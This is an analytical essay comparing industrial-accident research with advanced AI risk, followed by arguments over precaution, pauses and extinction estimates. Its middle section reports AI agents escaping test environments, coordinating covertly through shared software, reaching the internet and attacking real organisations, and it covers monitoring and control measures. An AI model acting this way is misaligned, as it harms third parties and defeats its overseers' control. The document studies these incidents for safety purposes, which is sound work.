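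Kent wanted governments to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it. At Brookhaven, the committee had first described a risk limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and removed the phrase after Kent complained. He believed the government had by then relied partly on the original report in approving the collider. In April 2003, nearly three years after the collider started running, the laboratory's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

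## Do the lessons of industrial accidents carry over to advanced AI?

The organisational lessons of industrial accidents apply fairly well to advanced AI, but the methods of calculating harm mostly do not. In 2026 two AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models under test had attacked real computer systems outside the test. The events before the largest attack resemble Bhopal, because staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier and had not switched on safeguards that might have stopped it. But EPA can estimate how far from a tank a gas leak could do harm, and nobody can make a similar estimate for an AI model, which can also search for a way out.

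### Why Perrow thought some accidents were unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the Three Mile Island accident and concluded that even excellent management could not have ruled it out. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems will eventually have a serious accident because of how their parts fit together.

Perrow looked first at how a system's parts interact. When a machine on an assembly line breaks, the machines after it stop, and everyone can see why. In a reactor, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned, and operators must work out what is happening from indirect readings. He called these complex interactions. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested that it had closed. Designers cannot check every possible interaction, since a system of only 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups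 of three.

He also looked at coupling, or how quickly trouble in one part of a system spreads to the next. A tightly coupled system has "no slack or buffer or give between two items", according to a definition quoted in *When accidents are normal*. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a class can be postponed if the lecturer is ill. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a normal accident, meaning one that follows from the system's design, even if it rarely happens.

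He doubted that better organisation could solve the problem. Operators of a complex system need freedom to improvise, but in a tightly coupled one they must follow central instructions immediately, and he thought no organisation could provide both that freedom and that control. Extra safeguards also add parts that can interact.

Perrow therefore asked which technologies were worth keeping. He sorted them by their potential for catastrophe and the cost of the alternatives.

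| What to do | Perrow's reason | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | The risk outweighs any reasonable benefit | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power |
| Restrict | A catastrophe is possible, but the technology is very useful or hard to replace | Some shipping, genetic engineering |
| Improve | The system partly corrects itself, and modest efforts would make it safer | Chemical plants, aviation, mining |

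Perrow's *Normal Accidents* came out shortly before Bhopal and listed chemical plants among the technologies to improve. Perrow later wrote that Bhopal and Chernobyl were not normal accidents in his sense, because ordinary failures by managers and designers explained them. His theory is also hard to test because it sets no date by which an accident must happen, so decades of safe operation do not count against it.

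### Dangerous systems with few accidents

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and called them high-reliability organisations. These organisations seemed to combine central control with local discretion, which Perrow thought impossible. A carrier has a strict chain of command, but even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

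*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the habits such organisations share. They assign overlapping duties so that people check one another's work, value maintenance as well as invention, and investigate small irregularities. After a failure, they try to improve the system before they look for someone to blame.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near-accidents, some of them caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, apparently a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring rang the wrong bell at an airfield in Wisconsin, so pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off.

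Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow, though no American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The Berkeley research shows that organisation matters a great deal, but the organisations it describes had generous budgets, years of practice and equipment that changed slowly. AI companies have the budgets but lack the other two.

### From Bhopal and Chernobyl to AI

In *What Do Bhopal And Chernobyl Have To Do With Artificial Intelligence?*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat made an early version of the comparison. The essay appeared on Gizmodo's io9 site, probably in early 2015, since it describes warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as about a month old.

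Barrat argues that invention runs far ahead of responsible control. He writes that thousands of people died before Union Carbide learned not to make pesticides in crowded places, and he asks whether AI must also cause a disaster before people apply ethics to it. He concludes that ethical oversight and a science of understanding and monitoring intelligent machines should come first.

The examples support part of this by showing that companies and governments may fail to act until people have died. But they do not show that AI could cause a comparable disaster. Barrat bases that claim on separate arguments about machines that improve themselves and resist being switched off. He also leaves out technologies that people treated cautiously from the start, such as genetic engineering, whose pioneers paused some experiments in 1974 to agree on safety rules. And ignorance only partly explains Union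 Carbide's failure, since the company's own inspectors had listed 61 hazards two years before the leak.

Kroll and colleagues reviewed published research on accidents to study how organisations fail, and drew six lessons that they think AI developers have not learned. The lessons are that organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, constantly rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators.

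Chernobyl illustrates several of these. Soviet leaders demanded that reactors be built quickly, and managers delayed the fatal safety test into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas. A 1992 international review found that operators had broken some rules and that a design flaw in the shutdown rods briefly raised the reactor's power as they went in. Kroll and colleagues understate these problems when they write that investigators found no specific component failure and no departure from procedure. Soviet engineers had seen the rods' effect at another reactor in 1983, which strengthens the broader point because people knew about the hazard and had not removed it.

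Kroll and colleagues conclude that a model's test scores cannot show that the whole system around it is safe. They also reject worries about disasters from hypothetical future AI as a distraction from how people use the technology now.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea that the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven astronauts. Normalization of deviance happens when people come to accept a breach of their own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. The night before Challenger's final launch, engineers who feared the cold would make the seals fail had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

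Barkett and colleagues compare this with Three Mile Island, where operators had grown used to working around small faults, and with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where Boeing's employees had done much of the regulator's safety analysis. They find four causes of drift:

- commercial or political pressure to move fast
- false confidence from past success
- warnings that don't reach the people who decide
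- outside oversight that loses its independence

They argue that all four now exist at the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety tests.

Bhopal would have fitted the argument just as well, since staff there let one safeguard after another lapse. But all three cases that Barkett and colleagues chose ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often similar pressures end harmlessly. Barkett and colleagues accept that their evidence is consistent with drift but does not prove it. They suggest a useful test for future research, which is to check whether companies change their safety policies when they discover new dangers, a sign of learning, or loosen them when competitors move ahead, a sign of drift.

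### Agents that left their tests

An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task by running code and using other software. Companies test how well their agents can break into computers, normally on machines isolated from the internet. They often turn off some of the usual safeguards to measure everything the model can do.

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of such a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents had been set extremely hard problems and went looking for the answers. Agents meant to work alone had learned to use a shared piece of software as a message board, where they passed on ways of reaching the internet. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and about 1,200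 used the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Some agents refused to take part, and the rest did not improve their test scores because they had guessed wrongly how OpenAI would mark the answers.

The agents had left their first message on 12 May. Later that month an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the next stage did not know how far this had gone. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared software. Staff closed the security holes they knew about, rebuilt the software and restarted the tests. By 11 July the agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's security alarm alerted staff on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

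METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had also given a more general warning. It assessed AI agents inside four companies, including OpenAI, and concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that could survive serious efforts to stop them. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its competitor Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, beginning in April, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. In four of the runs, the fictional company that the models were supposed to attack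 shared its name with a real website. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

*More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes further cases disclosed on one day in August. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented identities to help it plant malicious software.

Both companies responded quickly once they understood what had happened. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. OpenAI paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable agents during tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

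OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning in May, so the public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of why nobody acted on it.

### A normal accident or another Bhopal?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the break-in and argues that people should even welcome accidents that teach lessons without doing too much damage. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, a student's program that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the early internet. The shock led to the creation of the first national team for computer emergencies.

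Perrow's idea that accidents arise from unexpected interactions in complex systems fits this case. OpenAI had provided the shared software so that agents could install other programs, and nobody expected it to become a message board and a route to the internet. His idea of tight coupling fits much less well, because 60 days passed between the first message and the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. People had time to act, and some of them had seen the problem.

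Safeguards were also available. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company improved the monitoring after studying these events. But it was already monitoring many other uses of its models and had not extended this to these tests. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

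This case looks more like Bhopal than like a normal accident. OpenAI had a better reason than Union Carbide for leaving safeguards off, since it wanted to know what the model could do without them. But a company that removes a model's safeguards needs to be much surer of its containment.

The magazine *Reason* places AI beside nuclear plants in Perrow's scheme. *Normal accidents, artificial life, and meaningful human control* more usefully describes language models as having been complex but loosely coupled until developers began connecting them to other software. On this view, developers partly choose how tightly coupled their systems are, and they can build in delays and points where a person must approve the next step.

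### What the differences change

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of those lessons say that AI has far more uses than nuclear weapons, is harder to detect, depends heavily on private companies and presents risks that experts dispute. Hatz replies that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings about policies that failed, and ambitious proposals. This is a good defence of using history to find ideas, but a comparison that does not depend on close similarity cannot show that a policy that worked for reactors will work for AI.

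For worst-case disclosure, the most serious difference is that AI has no agreed physical model of harm. EPA can convert a quantity of chlorine into a release rate and a distance, but no formula converts an AI model's size or test scores into a number of people harmed. Perrow's sorting has the same problem, because experts disagree about AI's potential for catastrophe. Perrow's sorting is easier to apply to a particular practice. For example, testing an agent's hacking skills on machines with a route to the internet has a fairly easy alternative, which is to remove the route.

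Engineers can still search for hazards without a formula. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied a method from aviation and other dangerous industries to a described AI system. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, and works out how each control could fail, for example by acting too late, and what could cause each failure. Mylius found that this could reveal causes that less structured discussions might miss. His example included agents opening unauthorised communication channels and staff shutting a system down too late, both of which happened at OpenAI the following year. He worked only on paper, so the trial does not show that the method would have prevented anything.

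An AI model also has no fixed site or neighbourhood, so rules about where to build, or who lives within six miles, are of little use. One of Anthropic's models published a harmful program that ran on 15 outside systems in about an hour, including one at a company the model had not been targeting. Outsiders still need warnings and instructions, and may need them more, because organisations can be harmed without noticing.

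Unlike chemicals, AI agents can look for weaknesses in whatever contains them. Multiplying the chances that separate safeguards fail was already misleading at Bhopal, and it is even less meaningful when an agent can keep testing all the safeguards and tell other agents what it finds. Agents are more like the attackers who worried the Department of Justice, because those attackers choose where to strike.

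The agents in these cases were mostly pursuing the tasks their developers had set, and Anthropic thinks its three incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' values. But false beliefs about the test do not fully explain the agents' behavior. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real, and that did not make it stop. A newer research model ended its attack once it concluded that its target was real, but Anthropic cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. The lesson from industrial accidents that still applies is to prefer barriers that work whatever the agent intends, much as EPA counts only passive safeguards in a worst-case scenario. Developers also need monitors that the agents cannot influence.

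High-reliability organisations rely on long experience with familiar equipment, so their lessons apply less well to AI, which changes quickly. Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737, while Barkett and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are little more than a decade old. A good safety record with one model may be weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe. Large chemical plants must review safety before they make a significant change to a process, and AI developers could reasonably treat each new model as such a change. Barkett and colleagues similarly want new evidence of safety for every generation.

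There have also been very few AI accidents, and none on the scale of Bhopal. Anthropic's six runs work out at about one in 23,500, but four of them came from a single badly chosen name, so the rate is a poor guide to the next set of tests and an even worse guide to the chance of a catastrophe. It is still worth counting near misses and investigating their causes, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to do this systematically.

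AI developers have one advantage over chemical engineers in that they can replay an accident many times in a sealed test, changing one condition at a time. Nobody could do that with Tank 610 at Bhopal. But developers can only replay a failure that someone has already seen.

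## Should the worst case stop or slow the development of advanced AI?

In the worst case, advanced AI could end humanity. That is a good reason to require precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm they might prevent. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because advanced AI might also save a great many lives. A pause would be worth the delay if people used it to make AI substantially safer, but a pause by only some developers might achieve little.

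### The case for precaution

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price proposes that, for any hazardous activity, the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Price, who helped run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was answering a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of an AI catastrophe as fearmongering. He argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to set the danger aside, much as it falls on the prosecution in a criminal trial, because in both cases one kind of mistake is far worse than the other.

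Price suggests commercial flying as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. About one flight in ten million has a serious accident. If people accepted the same chance of losing all eight billion lives, the expected toll would be 800 deaths. But it is unclear what should count as one flight in AI development, since a limit for each new model would allow far more total risk than a limit for the whole of AI development. The rule also covers only which dangers deserve attention, so people could follow it, study AI closely and still decide to build it.

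In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, uses maximin to argue for regulating AI. He accepts that nobody can calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, but says that most experts consider it substantial. He thinks governments should regulate now because the worst case would be better than if they waited for precise figures.

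He gives more detail in an article with two other law professors, *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024). They want governments to license AI systems before companies develop them, and to oversee design, training, testing and release. They compare AI with nuclear reactors and research on deadly viruses, which governments permit, but not for everyone.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI, even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens humanity. They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them.

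Lawyers could challenge both parts of this argument. International courts have stopped short of declaring the precautionary principle binding on every state, and Druzin and colleagues accept that its exact content is disputed. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty that protects the right to life, so the duty would be harder to establish in one of the two leading AI countries. A government could also claim to have met the duty with fairly light rules.

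In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in 2023 with the first atomic test in 1945, when physicists had not entirely ruled out setting fire to the atmosphere. In its technical report, OpenAI said that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for more research. Häggström points out that the Los Alamos physicists' report ended in much the same way.

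The comparison is fair as a point about consent, since in both cases a few people decided on behalf of everyone. It is weaker as a point about danger, because igniting the atmosphere would have killed everyone at once, whereas a model that could copy itself would still be many steps from killing anyone. The Los Alamos report that Häggström quotes is also imperfect evidence of what the physicists believed before the test, since it dates from 1946, a year afterward.

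### The case against regulating for the worst case

The legal scholar John McGinnis makes the opposite case in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022). He argues that regulators would hold back progress because they could not tell which research was dangerous, especially when the danger was neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules could give hostile countries an advantage, and that nobody could reliably verify an international ban on research. He wants governments to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat.

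McGinnis's worry about verification is serious, but a government that cannot tell dangerous research from safe research would also struggle to decide what to subsidise. He also wrote before GPT-4, and his view that the danger is not imminent looks less plausible now that AI agents have left their test environments and attacked other organisations.

In *The Folly of AI Regulation*, Yun (2024) argues that a rule that prevents a particular harm can still leave people worse off if it slows innovation. He recommends the fairly restrained approach governments took to the early internet. That approach suits harms that a government can correct later, but not extinction.

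Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, mainly objects to the methods of precaution. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), she describes how American drug companies must test a medicine on people under supervision before they can sell it. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires strict testing of the AI applications it classes as riskiest. Howell argues that these frameworks suit older systems built to analyse large sets of data, but not language models. She prefers separate rules for specific applications.

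A language model can write a poem, a contract or a program for breaking into a computer, so nobody can list all its uses and test each one. Arbel and colleagues argue that governments should regulate the technology itself as well as its uses, because a model's abilities can surprise even its developers.

For catastrophic risks, their conclusion is more convincing. The agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during tests, before any customer had used them, so rules about applications would not have covered them. The AI Act's rules are not based entirely on applications either. The Act puts extra duties on developers who use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

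### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI are based on neither relevant past events nor a tested theory, so they are guesses that look scientific because they are numbers. By contrast, an insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Governments must also choose which speculative dangers to worry about, and they give little attention to some, such as an alien invasion.

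The estimates do vary enormously.

| Date | Who made the estimate | What they were estimating | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Late 2023 | AI researchers in a large survey | Extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, within 100 years | 5% (median) |
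| October 2023 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | A catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | 10–25% |
| December 2024 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks | Extinction caused by AI within 30 years | 10–20% |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |

The highest figure is about 65 times the lowest. Some of the gap arises because the questions differed, but the two groups in the 2022 tournament answered the same question, and their answers still differed by a factor of eight after months of debate.

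Tokson replies that experts have a basis for their estimates. He divides extinction into three steps: people build AI more capable than themselves, they fail to align it with human goals, and it then wipes them out. Each step has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go, one AI system deleted data it was supposed to sort, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. Forecasters can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the results.

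Splitting the problem into three steps may not narrow the estimate much, however. If forecasters' estimates for each step range from 10 to 80 per cent, the chance of all three ranges from 0.1 to 51 per cent. Tokson also overstates how much experts agree. He says a majority put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but in the 2023 survey between 38 and 51 per cent did, depending on the wording of the question. Still, his precedents make the danger more credible than an alien invasion, and his maximin argument requires little more than that.

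Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism also makes it harder to argue against precaution. If nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can show that the expected benefits outweigh it, and maximin is meant for that situation. Tokson, however, would not need maximin if officials could rely on an estimate of 5 per cent, because the expected toll would be 400 million deaths and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support very expensive precautions.

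*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) argues that officials cannot avoid judging probability, because doing nothing is also a decision. It rejects the precautionary principle and recommends that agencies publish both a cost-benefit analysis and a written justification, since the figures alone are unreliable when they come from multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. Publishing both would at least let critics see which guess determined the decision.

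Narayanan and Kapoor later set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called AI transformative and said they expected its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the technology will.

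They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasts of sudden catastrophe depend on. They plan to test this regularly by asking agents to do open-ended research. In their first trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Tests like these could give governments better evidence than a survey of opinions, though a warning helps only if it comes early enough for them to act.

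### Are the benefits small enough to give up?

Gardiner's version of maximin applies when a threat is realistic, its outcome would be unacceptable, nobody has reliable probabilities for it, and people would lose little by avoiding it. AI comes fairly close to meeting the first three conditions. The threat is realistic in the sense that many specialists take it seriously and developers have already lost control of some agents, though none of those agents came close to threatening humanity. Extinction is plainly unacceptable, and estimates of its probability vary too widely to be reliable.

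The condition about losing little is much harder to meet. Arbel and colleagues accept that AI could improve medicine, farming, education and disaster relief, and they offer four reasons for putting caution first:

- Many benefits bring harms with them. Economic growth from AI, for example, could come with unemployment and inequality.
- Avoiding extinction can be worth even enormous losses, because human life is already valuable and people will go on inventing things without advanced AI.
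- Governments could relax the rules in an emergency, such as a deadly pandemic that AI might help to stop.
- People have a moral duty to take the safer route, and future generations can always choose to speed up.

The point about harms is weak in the case of medicine, because curing a disease does not require anyone to lose a job. Relaxing the rules in an emergency might not work if researchers then needed years to develop the AI. Future generations could speed up development, but that would be too late for people who had died of a disease that AI might have cured. The best reply is that extinction would be worse than even enormous losses, but the strength of that reply depends on how likely extinction is and how much a precaution would reduce the chance.

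Cancer kills about ten million people a year. If pausing AI for a year delayed a complete cure by a year, about ten million more people would die. That equals the expected deaths from a 1 in 800 chance of killing eight billion people, so by this rough calculation the pause would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent would have to believe that the pause could remove about a third of the danger. If the estimate were 25 per cent, the pause would have to remove only a two-hundredth of the danger.

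The actual harm from a pause in developing the most capable models would probably be smaller, because researchers could continue to use existing models and specialised medical tools. New treatments must also go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues think governments should ask how to make trials faster. Faster trials would let patients benefit sooner from the AI that already exists, but would also make a delay to future AI more harmful.

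The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that it may be worthwhile to "find the cure for cancer a bit later" if the extra time goes into learning how to control AI. He also notes that many people who argue for moving quickly stand to profit from it. That is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but patients could also benefit from faster development.

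The choice is much easier when it concerns a particular precaution. Patients lose almost nothing if a dangerous test is kept off the internet, so that precaution easily meets Gardiner's condition. Stopping all development does not meet it, because far more would be given up. For the same reason, banning an insecticide was harder to justify at Bhopal than storing less of the gas.

### How much risk would longer lives justify?

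In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his simplest model, he assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

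American officials value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. In the model, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption. Society should start using AI because this loss is smaller than the 10 per cent gained from growth. If the chance were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent and society should not start.

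As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to further consumption, so eventually they should stop using AI. When they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, and people should use AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer but run a one in three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much even unlimited wealth can improve life, and people should stop after four and a half years. They would then be 57 per cent richer and have run a total extinction risk of 4 per cent.

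In a second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at that moment. AI may also halve the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth to 10% | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | AI gives everyone unlimited consumption, with no change in the death rate |
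|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Longer lives make such a difference because the gain is in years of life, which is also what people would lose in extinction. Extra years do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. With γ at 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26 per cent even if AI did not raise growth. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent but cut the death rate by only a tenth, the largest acceptable risk would be about 10 per cent. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much AI would improve health, which is as uncertain as the danger.

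These figures compare adopting AI at once with never adopting it, and Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until AI is safer. Suppose that γ is 2, AI would halve the death rate, and the risk today is 10 per cent. Adopting AI at once is then better than a permanent ban, but waiting ten years would be better still if it brought the risk below about 5 per cent, as would waiting one year if it brought the risk below about 9.5 per cent. An online commentary on the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that a pause was the best choice in some cases.

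There are good reasons not to treat Jones's figures as safety limits. He counts a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse because nobody is left to recover. The results can also be strange. When Jones gives more weight to future generations in one example, he finds that halving the death rate would justify a 90 per cent risk of extinction, because so many future people would live longer if humanity survived.

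In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones later calculated that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that comes to about 5 per cent of national output a year. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of output was justified even without counting future generations. Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.

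This conclusion is easier to accept than any limit on extinction risk, because people can support safety research whether or not they want to slow AI down. But it holds only if the money would actually reduce the danger, and nobody has measured how much a billion dollars would reduce it.

### A ban, a pause or something less

Maximin would imply a permanent ban if extinction by AI were the only worst case that mattered. The ban would prevent all the benefits of more advanced AI, and governments would have to enforce it everywhere. None of the precautionary writers discussed here relies on a permanent ban, and Arbel and colleagues explicitly reject a ban on research and development.

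A pause in AI development keeps the benefits available for later. In March 2023 many AI researchers and industry leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models, but no pause followed. A pause does not by itself make AI safer, so its value depends on what people do with the time. It would be most useful if it had a stated aim, such as working out how to contain AI agents during tests, and a condition for starting again.

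Conditional release lets a company release a model once it has met certain safety requirements. Governments can act quickly against a model they consider dangerous. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled them for every customer within hours. It restored them on 1 July. An order like this can hold back a model, but without published criteria other companies cannot tell what they must do to avoid a similar order.

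A check before public release also comes too late for some dangers. Häggström points out that staff have to run a model to test it, which is risky if the model can manipulate people. A capable model might also hide its abilities during the tests. The most important conditions should therefore apply before a company gives a new model tools or network access.

Applying risk limits from other industries would replace case-by-case judgment with a numerical threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable and a chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's chance of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The superforecasters' estimate is about 1 in 20,000 a year, between the two British limits. The researchers' median of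 5 per cent over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times Britain's upper limit, though it includes outcomes short of extinction.

It also matters whether a limit on acceptable risk applies to AI development as a whole or to each new model. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in 2023 that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from continued AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to every new model. If each release carried a separate 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

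Koessler and colleagues advise companies not to base the decision on risk limits alone, because estimates are unreliable and a strict limit gives people an incentive to produce low ones. The space shuttle shows how strong that incentive can be. Price recalls that NASA's managers gave 1 in 100,000 as their target for the risk of a catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

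Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. For example, a company might tighten security once a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Testers can measure an ability more easily than a risk, but somebody still has to judge how dangerous the ability is.

Resilience means preparing society to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence and say it "must become central", because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Stronger computer security and faster detection of new diseases would help whether an attack came from a person, a company's agent or a model that anyone could download. They would also be useful if the predictions of extinction proved wrong.

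Nobody can recover from extinction, so resilience helps against the worst case only if it stops a smaller disaster from growing. Kapoor and colleagues want alignment to be one of the defences, and they accept that slowing change can provide time. They object to defending existing institutions for their own sake, such as by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

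A developer might accept all the arguments for caution and still conclude that if it stopped, a competitor would only take the same risk instead. McGinnis makes a similar point about countries. Druzin and colleagues add that strong Chinese models, such as those from DeepSeek and Alibaba, have intensified competition with American companies.

Whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger depends on how the risks combine. Suppose that two companies each plan to build a system with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, one company's decision to stop cuts the total chance of a catastrophe from almost 4 per cent to 2 per cent. If only the first very powerful system matters, and the other company would soon build an equally dangerous one, stopping doesn't change the risk. If in that case the other company is more careless and its system has a 5 per cent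 chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping raises the risk from 2 per cent to 5 per cent.

Every company can believe that its rivals are more careless than it is, and Häggström describes how this belief helped create the race to build advanced AI. DeepMind's founders wanted to build superintelligence for everyone's benefit. Distrust of DeepMind then contributed to the founding of OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI to the founding of Anthropic and xAI. Each new company may have hoped to make the outcome safer, but it also added to the competition.

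Häggström also doubts that rivals would always press ahead with advanced AI. He argues that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American leaders to destroy the world. That gives both governments a reason to agree on limits, though each might still doubt that the danger was real or that the other would keep the agreement.

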